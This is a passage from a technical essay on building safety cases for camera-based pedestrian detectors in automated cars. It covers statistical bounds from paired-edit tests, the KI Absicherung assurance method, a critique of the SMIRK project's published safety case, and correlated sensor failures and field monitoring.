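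The safety case also needs to link any limit on errors in single images to the car's behavior. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for this part of the argument, based on patterns of misperception that are hazardous for a particular driving system. For example, a car that takes ten images per second may cope if its detector misses a pedestrian in one image, but not in ten in a row.

The steps need several types of evidence, because each leaves a different gap.

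| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates by group | The detector misses more people in one group than in another | The cause of the difference |
| Paired edits | A named cue does or does not affect detection | Cues missing from the list, and flaws in the edits |
| Saliency maps | A region is worth testing | Which property of the region matters |
| Concept tests | A layer contains information about legs or pavements | Whether the detector uses it, unless researchers also remove it |
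| Changed training data | The cue predicts the label less well in training | Whether the detector has stopped using the cue |
| Field monitoring | Failures do or do not show up in real traffic | Misses that nobody notices |

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the developers collect n independent pairs in which the detector finds the person in the control version. If it loses a proportion p of such people when the cue changes, the probability of seeing no losses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

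p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a loss rate below 1 in 1,000, developers therefore need about 3,000 pairs with no lost detections, and each loss raises the bound.

| Lost detections | Upper bound with 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

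Five losses in 3,000 pairs are only 0.17%, but the true rate could plausibly be twice that.

A test with 3,000 pairs also rejects many good detectors. A detector that loses 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing without a loss. Developers who expect a few losses should plan a larger test from the start.

The detector has to pass the test for every cue, so testing many cues doesn't require making each test stricter, as it would in a search for shortcuts. If the detector exceeds the limit on even one cue, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

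A passing result is weaker evidence if developers tested several versions to get it. Suppose they train ten versions that each lose exactly 1 in 1,000 detections, and test each on new photographs. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The safety case should therefore report the failed versions too.

The formula assumes that each pair provides new information. A hundred edits of one photograph show the same person in the same pose and light, so if the person is easy to detect, the detector will probably find them in all hundred. Thirty photographs with 100 edits each make 3,000 pairs, but in the extreme case these provide no more information than 30 pairs, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

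A standard approximation covers the cases in between:

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of edits per photograph and ρ is the correlation between the results of two edits of the same photograph. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 3,000 pairs equivalent to about 275 independent ones (3,000 / 10.9), which gives a bound of about 1.1%. If no edit makes the detector miss a person, the developers can't estimate ρ from the results. The safest design uses each person and each place only once. Results from neighbouring video frames are also correlated, and results from many photographs of one street are correlated to a lesser degree.

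### KI Absicherung's assurance argument

The KI Absicherung project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with 24 partners and a budget of €41 million. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) describes its method, which starts from hazards and derives safety goals and then requirements for the detector. The partners list the weaknesses of neural networks that could violate a requirement. For each weakness, they choose a metric and a countermeasure, and they use the change in the metric as evidence in the assurance case. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) also describes the approach as risk-based.

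One of Hüger's examples concerns a network's sensitivity to small changes in the image. The requirement is that the network keep working under disturbances likely to arise from the operating conditions and the camera, and the metric is its performance on corrupted images. The countermeasure is AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image. The partners tested it on 14 kinds of corruption that were not used in training.

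A shortcut would fit the same scheme. The requirement would be to find people wherever they stand, the metric would be detections lost in paired edits, and the countermeasure could be training with swapped backgrounds. Hüger's worked examples deal with unreliable confidence scores, image damage and deliberate attacks, and none of them changes the scene around a pedestrian. The project developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms. The most relevant include a consistency check on heatmaps and a training method that enforces concepts, but neither shows by itself that a detector has stopped using the background.

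The project's architecture also surrounds the detector with a monitor and a plausibility check, so the argument does not depend on the network alone. According to the German science news service idw, the project created an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument. Agreeing on this method is easier than agreeing that a particular detector is safe. Feifel wrote in the dissertation on body-part concepts that no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument yet existed.

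### SMIRK's published safety case

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case for its pedestrian detector, so readers can check the argument against the numbers. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

The operating conditions are narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects anything that looks too different from the training images. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks and a final one based on simple rules.

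The team trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight pedestrian figures and saved three others for the final test. Testing on different figures is a sensible guard against a detector that memorises particular ones.

The case also addresses one real shortcut. The simulated scenes contain only what the developers put there, so a detector could do almost perfectly in training by treating anything on the empty road as a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that they had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. In the final test, the detector still mistook some pyramids for people, but the anomaly detector rejected all of them. This is good evidence about simple shapes but little evidence about dustbins, signposts or animals. The team acknowledges that its negative examples varied very little.

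The anomaly detector seems to have introduced a spurious cue of its own. The table shows missed pedestrians in the final test, which had about 69,300 images of each figure.

| Figure | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most misses of the child occurred more than 80 m away, outside the operating conditions. All the misses that the anomaly detector added occurred within 50 m. None of the three training figures wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the construction worker because of his clothing. Changing only his clothes would test this.

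The safety case allows a miss rate of up to 7% within 50 m, and the system's overall rate was 3.2%. But the published counts imply at least 2,546 misses in roughly 30,700 images of the construction worker, or 8.3%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker, so the average hid this failure.

The braking tests could not reveal the problem. The worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and in four slightly altered copies, and the car braked every time. Even if all eight tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 31%.

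Another limit is looser in the results table than in the written requirement. Under the requirement, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in at least 99% of five-image sequences. In the final test, the complete system missed more than that in 2.3% of sequences. The team counted this as a pass because the results table allows 3% rather than 1%.

The safety case contains no test that swaps the background. The road and fields hardly vary, so the tests can't show whether the detector depends on them. That matters little while SMIRK stays on this road, but extending the operating conditions to a town would require new evidence.

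### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

A detector could pass every test on the list and still rely on a cue that nobody has considered. Abrecht and colleagues accept that analysis and testing will always be incomplete, and write that developers must allow for undiscovered properties when they estimate the remaining risk. A safety case therefore cannot show that a detector has no shortcuts, but it can support a bounded claim if another part of the case addresses the unknown ones.

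A random sample of real encounters tests every cue at once, including cues that developers have not identified. If a detector finds all of 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians, its total miss rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%, whatever the causes. The sample may miss rare cases, however. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is a wheelchair user on the carriageway, there is a 74% chance that the sample includes none, so the detector could miss every such pedestrian and still pass. Developers can add more wheelchair users to the test, but they cannot do the same for rare cases they have not thought of.

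Radar or lidar may compensate when the camera-based detector misses a person, but only if the system is designed to act on radar or lidar alone. SMIRK brakes only when both radar and camera indicate a pedestrian, so its radar helps to prevent false alarms but can't make up for a missed person.

Even when either sensor can trigger the brakes, the benefit depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses fall within the same 1% of people, perhaps those partly hidden behind parked cars. Each sensor then misses 50% of this group and about 0.5% of everyone else:

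0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.25%

Each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged, but the two sensors fail together 25 times as often. Networks for different sensors can also share a shortcut if they were trained on data from the same streets, where nearly all pedestrians were on the pavement. In the IIHS tests, at least one of the two cars that failed to slow for a pedestrian dummy wearing reflective strips had radar as well as a camera.

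Field monitoring can reveal shortcuts that testing missed, because cars in use meet more situations than any test can include. If an unknown shortcut causes a miss in 1 of 100,000 encounters, a fleet needs about 300,000 encounters for a 95% chance of at least one such miss. A large fleet could reach that number quickly, but the car also has to detect the miss. It can compare the camera's output with that of other sensors, or flag a pedestrian who first appears in the detector's output at close range. If every sensor misses a person, the car has no record of the miss unless there is a collision or the driver intervenes.

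Monitoring also has to continue because streets change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. If developers retrain the network to fix a new failure, the earlier paired tests no longer support the claim and all have to be run again, because the new network may have the same benchmark score but rely on different cues.
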